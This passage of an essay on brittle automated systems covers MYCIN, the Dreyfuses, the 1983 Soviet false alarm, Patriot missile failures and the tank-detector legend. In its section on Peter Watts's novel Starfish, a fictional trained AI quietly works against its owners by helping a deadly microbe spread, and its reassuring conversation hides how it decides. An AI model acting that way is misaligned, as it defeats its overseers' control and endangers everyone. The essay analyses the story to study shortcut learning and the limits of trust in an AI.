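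His proposal, called a classifier system, gives every rule a numerical strength. Rules that fit the current situation bid a share of their strength for the right to act, and a winning rule passes its bid to the rule that set up its opportunity. Suppose rules A and B each start with 100 and bid a tenth of their strength. A acts first and passes 10 to whatever preceded it. B acts next, passes 10 to A and receives a reward of 50 from outside. B now has 140 and A is back to 100. The next time, B bids 14, so A ends up with 104. Over many rounds, the reward spreads back to rules that acted early and never received one directly.

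MYCIN's builders had faced the same problem. When several rules lead to a bad conclusion, it is hard to tell which is at fault, and they left that decision to the human expert. Even simple statistics were ambiguous. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that a rule that never applied in any test case might contain a mistake or might be a good rule for a rare situation.

Holland's system also makes new rules by recombining strong ones. A rule's condition can be written as a row of symbols, where 1 means that a feature is present, 0 that it is absent and # that it doesn't matter. If the system cuts the conditions 11## and ##00 in the middle and swaps the halves, it gets 1100, which is more specific than either original, and ####, which applies to everything. Most of the new rules are useless, and competition with other rules eliminates them.

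The system's symbols limit what it can learn this way. McCarthy made a similar point about Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which adjusted numerical settings but could not learn behaviour that no setting corresponded to. MYCIN had the same limitation. Its variables could not refer to different patients, so it would have needed a redesign to compare outcomes across patients.

Holland's general prediction has held up best of the three, because most of AI turned from written rules to learning. Most of that learning used methods other than his classifier systems, mainly neural networks, partly because classifier systems had trouble passing rewards back through long chains of rules. But learned systems are still brittle, as their reliance on shortcuts shows. Learning is also a poor way to discover rare, fatal dangers. A version of MYCIN that learned only from results would not have weakened its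 tetracycline rule until some cholera patients had died.

### The Dreyfuses: expertise is not rules

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, thought better rules would not help. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. An expert changes gear without thinking, because the situation resembles thousands of earlier ones. On their account, rules help people in the early stages, but experts no longer use them.

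The brothers supported this with a chess demonstration. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played very fast games while adding numbers read aloud to him at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums left him little attention for calculating moves. One player's performance is weak evidence, but it is hard to explain if he was consciously working through rules.

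If the Dreyfuses are right, a programmer who asks an expert for rules gets the ones the expert learned as a beginner. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik accept part of this in *Expert Systems* (1986), a guide based on several working projects. They advise developers to watch experts solve real problems instead of relying on the experts' own descriptions. Unlike the Dreyfuses, they expect this method to produce usable rules.

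The test by Yu and colleagues counts against the strong form of the Dreyfuses' view, since a rule-based program did as well as specialists on hard cases. A defender could answer that the specialists had only written summaries, and that intuition may help precisely when a doctor can see the patient. The cholera case also poses a problem for the brothers' view, because replacing lost fluid is an easy rule to state, and health workers with little training save lives by following it.

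The Dreyfuses' view is more convincing about deciding when a rule applies. A doctor who sees a patient with sunken eyes will notice that choosing an antibiotic is not the urgent problem, and it is hard to write rules for everything that might change which problem is urgent. Later systems that recognise faces or tumours without written rules support the claim that much skill is not a list of rules, but they also show that a computer can acquire some of that skill.

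### Choosing a narrow enough job

Bobrow and colleagues advised people building expert systems with the methods of 1986 on how to choose a problem. A suitable problem should take an expert an hour or two. Experts should deal with it routinely and be able to supply plenty of test cases. It should not depend heavily on common sense, which they called a "tar pit", or on understanding English, human intentions or complicated causes. They considered expert systems suited to work that was "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and rare".

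Their best example is R1, later called XCON, which worked out which components and cables a customer's computer order needed. Digital Equipment Corporation used it for over 97% of its orders for one family of machines. The first prototype made so many mistakes that the project was nearly cancelled three times, and reaching that level of use took more than 50 person-years of further work. The system grew from roughly 750 rules to about 3,500. About half of the new rules dealt with other types of computer or with tasks outside the original definition, such as laying out cables. R1 was therefore costly to extend, which is half of McCarthy's definition of brittle, but the savings paid for the extensions. Its errors usually left a customer waiting for a missing part.

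Even for a narrow job, one specialist's knowledge may not represent the whole field. The builders of a program that interpreted measurements from oil wells discovered late in development that its initial rules came from an expert who worked very differently from many colleagues. They had nearly run into Cornelius's problem, even though their program had no training sessions. Bobrow and colleagues recommend consulting several experts early on.

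The advice is sound for a company that can choose which orders to automate, but a hospital has less choice. Its routine cases arrive mixed with unusual ones, so someone has to sort them before entering any into the program. With MYCIN, the doctor using the program had to do this.

### Why hospitals never used MYCIN

MYCIN's builders intended to test it on the wards but never did. They stopped work on its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, a year before the results of the blinded test appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and six years before McCarthy published the cholera example.

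*Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons for this. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 typed questions, and doctors could not volunteer an important fact before MYCIN asked for it. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but the team had put off linking MYCIN to them. Most doctors preferred to phone a specialist. The program also ran only on expensive research computers, and the team did not want to rewrite it for smaller ones.

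After the first three years, the MYCIN team could find funding for its AI research but not for the medical side, and by 1977 its medical collaborators were moving on. Doctors at a teaching hospital had specialists nearby and may not have needed the help. The team rarely met the doctors elsewhere who might have needed it more. The builders said they had been naive to believe that good performance would be enough to win doctors over.

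Brittleness was one reason MYCIN did not enter clinical use. When McCarthy asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. MYCIN's builders said its knowledge was too narrow to justify the cost of using it for meningitis and blood infections alone.

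The number of questions MYCIN asked was already a problem, and widening that knowledge would have made it worse, because more rules meant more questions. Some of the team went on to build ONCOCIN, which helped doctors manage cancer treatment and had a screen modelled on the paper form they already filled in. In one version, the doctor entered a treatment plan first, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own.

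## Missile warning and air defence: 1983, 1991 and 2003

Operators of missile warning and air defence systems may have only a few minutes, or even one, to decide what to do, whereas a doctor who doubted MYCIN could phone a specialist. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. In 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

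### Sunlight over Montana

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had a ring of ground radars that could detect nuclear warheads as they rose above the horizon, which gave its leaders at most about 15 minutes to respond. In 1983 it added Oko, a group of satellites designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles soon after launch, which could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, then several more.

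Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the satellites' viewing geometry. Nine satellites in elongated orbits monitored the American missile fields in turn. The one monitoring them at the time, Cosmos 1382, was close to its highest point, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there the United States appeared as a thin line at the edge of the visible Earth. The designers had chosen this slanting view because sunlight reflected from the ground has to pass through a lot of air to reach a satellite at that angle, and the air absorbs much of the infrared. A rising missile soon climbs above most of the air, so its exhaust stands out against a dim background.

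High cloud is also above much of the air, but it usually causes no trouble because it scatters sunlight in every direction, and little of the light reaches any one point. Near the autumn equinox, though, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields. According to Forden and colleagues, a line from Cosmos 1382 to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, continued into space, would have met the sun when the alarm sounded. The clouds could then have acted as mirrors, reflecting sunlight into the satellite's view despite an angle that normally kept it out. The three researchers call their explanation a guess, but press reports collected by the National Security Archive also mention an investigation that blamed sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds.

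The alarm eventually showed five launches, but the reports may have shared a cause, as crashes would among ships whose computers Cornelius had trained. One alignment of the sun could light up several clouds in succession, and in that case the fifth report added almost nothing to the evidence from the first. The Soviet Union apparently dealt with this problem the following year by assigning a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from such a different angle that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

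### What Petrov knew

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where staff checked Oko's warnings before forwarding them to the main early-warning centre. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Oko could not take this into account, because its program looked for hot exhaust and had no representation of why anyone would launch a missile. Petrov also distrusted the satellites, which had only just come into service.

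Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which were more reliable, showed nothing unusual. That could not have helped Petrov much at first. If satellites gave about 30 minutes of warning and radars about 15, the radars would not have detected real missiles for roughly the first 15 minutes. During that time, he had to rely on the number of missiles reported and his doubts about the equipment.

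Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong, because an accidental launch of five missiles or a small strike on Soviet command posts would have looked the same. Another officer might have believed the alarm. Three and a half weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and RFE/RL comments that Petrov could have been forgiven for believing the warning in the tension of that month.

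Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says he reported a false alarm to his superiors, while Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Man Who Saved the World* says he broke procedure by not informing them. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but they add that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically and that officers there seem to have been calling him for information. If so, his superiors already knew about the alarm, and Petrov withheld only confirmation.

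The evidence doesn't support crediting Petrov's decision with preventing a retaliatory nuclear attack, although the University of Notre Dame's film notice, *The Man Who Saved the World* (2015), does so. It is unclear who could have authorised a launch that night, his bunker reported to another warning centre, and radar data would have contradicted the satellite data within minutes. His decision removed one step towards a possible war, but nobody outside the Soviet command knows how many steps remained. The military first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook.

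### A tenth of a second in binary

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2, about 1,500 miles an hour. They also expected it to run for only a few hours at each site, because crews would move it often to avoid detection. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews kept it running in fixed positions and used it against Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about Mach 5. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the US General Accounting Office, explains why one battery failed at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia.

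After the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object is inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out a real Scud.

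The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert the count into seconds, which means multiplying by 0.1. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third:

0.1 = 0.000 1100 1100 1100 1100 1100 1100 … in binary

The group 1100 repeats for ever, but the computer's registers, the slots that hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. GAO does not spell out how the computer used those bits. Keeping 23 of them after the point, with the last presumably reserved for the sign, and cutting off the rest reproduces its figures:

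1. 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, of which the computer keeps 838,860.
2. Each tick therefore loses 0.8 / 2²³ seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds.
3. A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks.
4. The total loss is 3,600,000 × 0.8 / 8,388,608, or about 0.343 seconds.

The first three columns below come from GAO. The last column is a calculation of how far the gate would have shifted for an aircraft flying at Mach 2.

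| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift for a Scud (metres) | Shift for a Mach 2 aircraft (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 46 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 111 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 166 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 230 |

Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width. That happened after about 20 hours, at 137 metres, and after 100 hours the shift was five times as large. (GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second, although its text gives 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680. At the lower speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

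A clock that loses about one part in a million should measure the one-second interval between two radar readings almost perfectly, since a Scud moves only about two millimetres in the time the clock loses. The accumulated error should matter only if the computer compares a slow time with a more accurate one. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion when they adapted Patriot for ballistic missiles but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed, so the errors no longer cancelled out.

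### Two weeks' notice

The Army learned of the drift before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the Project Office received their data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders had decided not to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut a battery down.

The Project Office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose a target. The office could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data, since a 20% shift in eight hours implies a 50% shift in 20 hours. Crews could have prevented the problem by switching the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and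 set the clock back to zero.

By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for over 100 hours. It did not engage an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* puts the number of wounded at 97. The corrected software arrived the next day, and Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

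Correct software would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might still have missed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well Patriots performed against Scuds.

### Was it just a bug?

One could object that the Dhahran failure was an ordinary programming error and has little to do with brittleness. The fault was present from the moment the clock started, and the Army corrected it within five days of seeing the Israeli data. Patriot needed a more accurate value for 0.1, not the new concepts that MYCIN would have needed to cope with cholera. A system with broad general knowledge would also have missed the Scud if it had used the same shortened number.

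The same error would have been almost harmless in the use the designers had assumed. After four hours of tracking a Mach 2 aircraft, the gate would have been off by about 9 metres. For a Scud after 100 hours it was off by 687 metres, about 75 times as much. The longer running time mattered more than the change of target, accounting for a factor of 25, while the Scud's higher speed accounted for a factor of about three. A battery that restarted every four hours would have kept even a Scud within about 27 metres of the gate's centre. If the gate was equally wide for aircraft, a Mach 2 aircraft would have slipped out of it after about 60 hours.

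Testers could have run Patriot many times for its planned few hours without seeing it lose a target this way. More careful programming might only have delayed the failure. Rounding 0.1 to the nearest available value, instead of truncating it, would have reduced the error to a quarter and postponed the failure from about 20 hours of running to about 80. Alpha Battery had been running for longer than that, so it would still have missed.

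The failure was also sudden in the way Woods describes, though its cause was gradual. The gate drifted by about 7 metres an hour, and the battery could still track Scuds until the drift reached the limit. Patriot had no built-in recorder that could have shown the trend.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, blames a gap between the people who develop such systems and the people who use them. It holds that specialists gave the upgrade low priority because they didn't expect operators to run the computer for so long. GAO instead reports that the new software was ready quickly and then waited for transport. Both sources agree about the mistaken assumption, which explains why the warning of 21 February was so vague. An ordinary bug became lethal because nobody had checked the software against a change in how it was used. The Army seems to have drawn a similar conclusion,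 since it later ran an endurance test to look for other problems that appear only after long running times.

### A Tornado on its way home

Patriot did its main job, defending against ballistic missiles, well during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage.

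In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions and so would directly threaten the battery. The battery's crew shot the aircraft down, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors.

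One factor was the rule for classifying missiles. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification signal. The programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them very broad. Broad criteria make sense for a battery that might have to fight anywhere, because fewer missiles are missed, but over Kuwait they also matched friendly aircraft on a normal approach, including the Tornado as it came down to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

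Another factor was the missing identification signal. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a coded radio query and a device on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado's encrypted reply, Mode 4, had passed a check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Aircrew had a procedure for flying home with a broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault.

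The battery could also have sent queries in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Loading them might have made no difference if the power failure had also disabled Mode 1. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see which aircraft were flying where. With that information, they might have recognised the silent object as a friendly aircraft.

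The crew had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not taught them to recognise false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

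### A missile that did not exist

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

This time the computer had classified something as a ballistic missile. The most detailed public explanation comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when several operated close together and followed the same aircraft. In that case, the classification rules may have worked as intended on data that matched no real object. The interceptor flew towards the predicted position,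 switched on its seeker and detected the F/A-18.

A precaution adopted after the Tornado's loss contributed to this accident. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders had kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would double-check before anything fired. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order removed the only thing preventing a launch. Like Donovan when he sent Speedy for selenium, he did not realise what his order would make the machine do.

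The official findings put more of the blame on the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the military's conclusion that two batteries misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, although the military did not say how in its public summary. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because he believed the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic operation years earlier. But the Defense Science Board, which had no earlier warning to defend, also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software.

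### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board compared the nine ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The way Patriot operated suited a heavy missile attack, in which most objects approaching a battery are hostile.

Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, yet those two were among only eleven targets they engaged in the war. At the same error rate, in battles with 500 enemy missiles and 500 friendly flights each, Patriots would shoot down a friendly aircraft in only about one battle in forty. This change in the ratio of friendly to enemy targets is label shift, as with flu in January and July. Two accidents are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but with so many friendly flights even a much lower rate would have been dangerous.

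Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, failure to answer an IFF query was also a poor sign that an object was hostile. If 1% of friendly flights had failed to answer, there would have been about 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles. Telling them apart would then have depended almost entirely on the flight-path criteria, which were too broad. The true failure rate is not public, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly in the war. The same weakness had shown up in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

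Patriot's confusion of aircraft with anti-radiation missiles was also a known risk. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had identified the problem before the war, but that the Army had neither corrected it nor included it in operators' training. The Tornado accident was therefore more clearly foreseeable than the failure at Dhahran.

### How crews came to trust automatic mode

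Hawley traces the problem to a decision made before Patriot entered service. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Wrong shots were an acceptable risk in a nuclear war, and there was little else at that altitude to hit. Patriot works in lower, crowded airspace, where a mistake is more likely and can kill a friendly crew. Early studies found its engagement rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

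That changed when ballistic missiles became the target, because they arrive too fast for people to manage every step. Crews used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and the Army was very pleased with the results. After the war, it reduced operators' training and experience. Trust in the system had some basis, since it did handle missiles well, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had watched it do so a day earlier. But success against missiles was little evidence of how well it could recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

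Petrov's job was to check the machine's warning. He had more than a minute to do it, and he knew something about nuclear strategy that was not in the satellite data. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had a poor link to headquarters and mostly saw what the computer showed them. A person with no independent information can do little more than approve the machine's answer. Staying alert while supervising automation is a separate and general difficulty.

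Requiring permission for every shot can make a missile defence too slow. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force allowed Patriots to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. The RAF's Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning covering every type of IFF failure. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

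## Peter Watts's Starfish and the story of the tank detector

The US Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode partly because it had done well against missiles. In *Starfish* (1999), a novel by Peter Watts that is free to read on his website, governments and companies similarly trust a machine because it has always protected computer files from viruses. They put it in charge of containing a microbe that could destroy nearly all life on Earth, and it helps the microbe instead. AI researchers have long told a similar, shorter story about a neural network that learned to recognise the weather when its makers wanted it to find tanks. Many people tell this story as fact, although it probably never happened.

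### A neutral party

The microbe, which the characters call ßehemoth, lives around hot vents on the floor of the Pacific. It absorbs nutrients much faster than ordinary life does, but in cold, salty water it burns too much energy and dies before it can drift to another vent. It wouldn't have this problem on land or in a warm body, and it could eventually starve everything else. Patricia Rowan, a senior executive, explains this to Yves Scanlon, a psychologist who has visited the crew of a power station at one of the vents and is now in quarantine. She puts the chance that they would regret releasing him at one in a thousand, or perhaps one in ten thousand, and says they can't take that risk.

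Containing the microbe means burning infected places, and no country trusts another to choose them. A consortium of governments and companies therefore gives the decision to a "smart gel", a mass of nerve tissue that forms its own connections. Rewards lower the electrical resistance along the pathways that produced a behaviour, so the gel repeats it more readily. The consortium picks the gel at random from those that guard the computer network, so that nobody can accuse a rival of preparing it. Every member takes part in retraining it, and it can act without permission.

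The gel first has a second gel installed near the station. The crew work out that this one controls a nuclear bomb. About every fifteen minutes, the second gel simulates the earthquake an explosion would cause, apparently waiting until the predicted damage on the coast is low enough. So far, the gels seem to be doing their job carefully.

### How the gel went wrong

Watts later describes events from the first gel's side, which makes its error easy to follow:

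1. On the network, complex programs that copy themselves attack simpler files. The gel learns to destroy the attackers and let the files through.
2. From these cases it picks up a general rule that simple systems are preferable to complex ones. It even learns an exception, because the rule doesn't seem to hold for systems below a certain complexity.
3. In its new job, it receives data on two self-sustaining systems, labelled "biosphere" and "ßehemoth". The labels mean nothing to it. It simulates the two together and finds that they can't coexist, and that the microbe displaces other life in about 71% of cases.
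4. The microbe is simpler and more efficient, so the gel prefers it. Its retraining still drives it to destroy the microbe's surroundings, so it looks for a way to move a living copy somewhere else.

Soon afterwards, an automated scheduler offers a submersible pilot eight and a half times his base pay to collect passengers from the vent that night. The crew, who have lived with the microbe for months, receive an unexplained order to wait for evacuation.

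| Choice | Simpler option | What the owners want |
|---|---|---|
| Files or viruses | Files | Files |
| Checkers or chess | Checkers | Either |
| The microbe or all other life | The microbe | All other life |

Simplicity is a shortcut here because, on the network, a gel that protects simple things behaves exactly like one that protects what its owners value. Both earn the same rewards, so training can't favor either one. A few exceptions might not have helped much. If one attack in a thousand were by a tiny virus on a large, intricate file, a gel that always protected the simpler system would still be right 99.9% of the time. A test of 500 attacks would have about a 61% chance of including no such case.

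Unlike the overloaded computer in "Ananke", the gel stays highly competent. It builds simulations, compares outcomes and makes a plan, and it fails only by its owners' standards. It treats even the 71% figure, which would have alarmed any of its owners, as a point in the microbe's favour.

The weakest step in the story is the gel's move from computer files to ecosystems. Watts prepares for it by giving the gel both as data about things that copy themselves, some of which are familiar to it. The gel still needs a measure of complexity that works equally well on a virus and a rainforest. The shortcuts that researchers have documented in real networks are usually much cruder, such as relying on a particular background in a photograph.

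### Checkers or chess

Scanlon objects that nobody knows what logic the gels use. Rowan answers that anyone who wants to know can ask them, and that this gel has done its job so far. She also took its request for a second gel as a good sign of humanlike loyalty to its own kind, but that loyalty should have worried her because humans are a different kind.

The gel's record was weaker evidence than Rowan thought. If a gel fails on a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in ten thousand, the smaller of the two risks she refused to take with Scanlon, Rowan would need about 30,000 tasks similar to the new one without a failure. The gel's years of protecting files don't count, because its shortcut gave the right answer there.

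Picking a gel at random prevented any one country from supplying a gel it had tampered with. But all the gels on the network had learned to let files pass and destroy viruses, so another gel would probably have had the same preference.

The gel's conversation reassured Rowan, but it was poor evidence of how the gel makes decisions, because talking is a separate skill. When a doctor typed "WHY" into MYCIN, the program showed the rule it was using. The gel instead gives responses it has learned, in phrases borrowed from other people, and plans to find out one day, when it is less busy, whether these exchanges mean anything.

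Scanlon gets round this by making it choose. He first has it agree to say that rewarded behaviour makes it "feel good". Then he asks how it would feel about playing chess. It has never played, so it looks the game up and says "Good". It gives the same answer for checkers. When he asks which would feel better, it says "Checkers" without hesitation. Neither game has anything to do with viruses or microbes, but checkers is much simpler.

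One answer is weak evidence, because a coin toss would produce it half the time and the gel might have picked checkers for another reason, such as a shorter game. If it had picked the simpler option in all of ten unrelated pairs, chance would be a poor explanation, with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Scanlon doesn't go on, because he has already understood. He says nothing because he resents how Rowan has treated him and wants to protect the crew.

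### A clock in a subway station

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, suggests in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that an anecdote in *Starfish* may allude to the tank story. In JoshTriplett's thread of the same name (2017) on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a reader recalled a similar story, probably from Watts's series. A network controlled a subway station's ventilation and was supposed to estimate the number of passengers from video. Because crowds followed a regular daily pattern, it relied on a clock on the wall instead. Then the clock stopped during rush hour, and people began to suffocate. Another reader was sure that the story came from the series, "probably the first" book, which is *Starfish*.

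This is only a recollection, and one detail looks wrong. A clock that stops during rush hour keeps showing that time, so the fans should have stayed at full power. Passengers would suffocate only if the clock stopped at a quiet time. The mechanism is still sound, because the clock could have predicted the need for air well for years, as long as it kept working and the crowds kept to their routine.

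### The network that learned the weather

Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) opens with a common version of the tank story. The US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set and keep the other half for testing. The network classifies all 100 test photographs correctly, which guessing would achieve about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

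Testing a network on held-back photographs catches overfitting, in which the network learns quirks of its training examples. It can't catch a shortcut that the test photographs share, as they do here. Branwen calls this second problem dataset bias and notes that some people who tell the story confuse it with overfitting. In their versions, the network fails on the held-back photographs, which would be overfitting.

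Branwen collected versions going back decades. They disagree about almost everything, as these five show.

| Year told | Photographs | What the network learned | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with tanks on a sunny day, without tanks on a cloudy day | Shadows | Researchers took more photographs in the same woods |
| 2002 | Crisp publicity shots of friendly tanks, blurred spy shots of enemy tanks | Picture quality | Robot tanks in a trial fired at everything or at nothing |
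| 2007 | NATO tanks in sunny Arizona, Warsaw Pact tanks on the winter steppes | Gloomy light | A demonstration for the military failed |
| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks, on two rolls of film | Which roll came out darker | The researchers noticed within hours |
| 2012 | A firing range with tanks in the morning, empty after lunch | The angle of the shadows | The network reported a tank that a dune hid completely |

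Even the weather differs between versions, with the tanks in sunshine in the 1992 version and under cloud in Kaufman's. One man remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

The 2011 version of the tank story comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. He told it alongside a story about a friend in Italy whose network could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores himself and found that the network could have done this from the notes in one corner of the page. He gave no names, date or institution for the tank story.

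The 1992 version is from an article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the critics of expert systems, who introduced it as a "legend". Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book that year but left out the word "legend". The brothers concluded that a network would need something like a human brain and upbringing to generalise as people do. Even if the story is true, it hardly supports that conclusion, because photographing both scenes in both kinds of weather would have removed the problem.

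### Fredkin's question

In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had retold the tank story, and claimed to be its source. He said that about fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard someone describe how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not tell Yudkowsky that anyone had checked this.

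Branwen thinks the talk was about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their system looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

The team's processing also makes it unlikely that the detector relied on brightness. It used the Laplacian, which compares each point in an image with its surroundings. In one simple form, the Laplacian multiplies a point's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of its four neighbours. A point of 90 among neighbours of 60 gives 360 − 240 = 120. If a sunnier day adds 50 to every point, the result is 560 − 440, also 120. The Laplacian therefore removes a uniform change in brightness, but it keeps the edges of shadows, which sunshine also produces. Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have had similar lighting anyway.

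On his account, people who heard Fredkin's question came to repeat it as a statement. Kanal and Randall couldn't publish results that would have contradicted it, and later tellers invented a reason for the difference in brightness and a story of how the researchers discovered it. The Dreyfuses then published a finished version.

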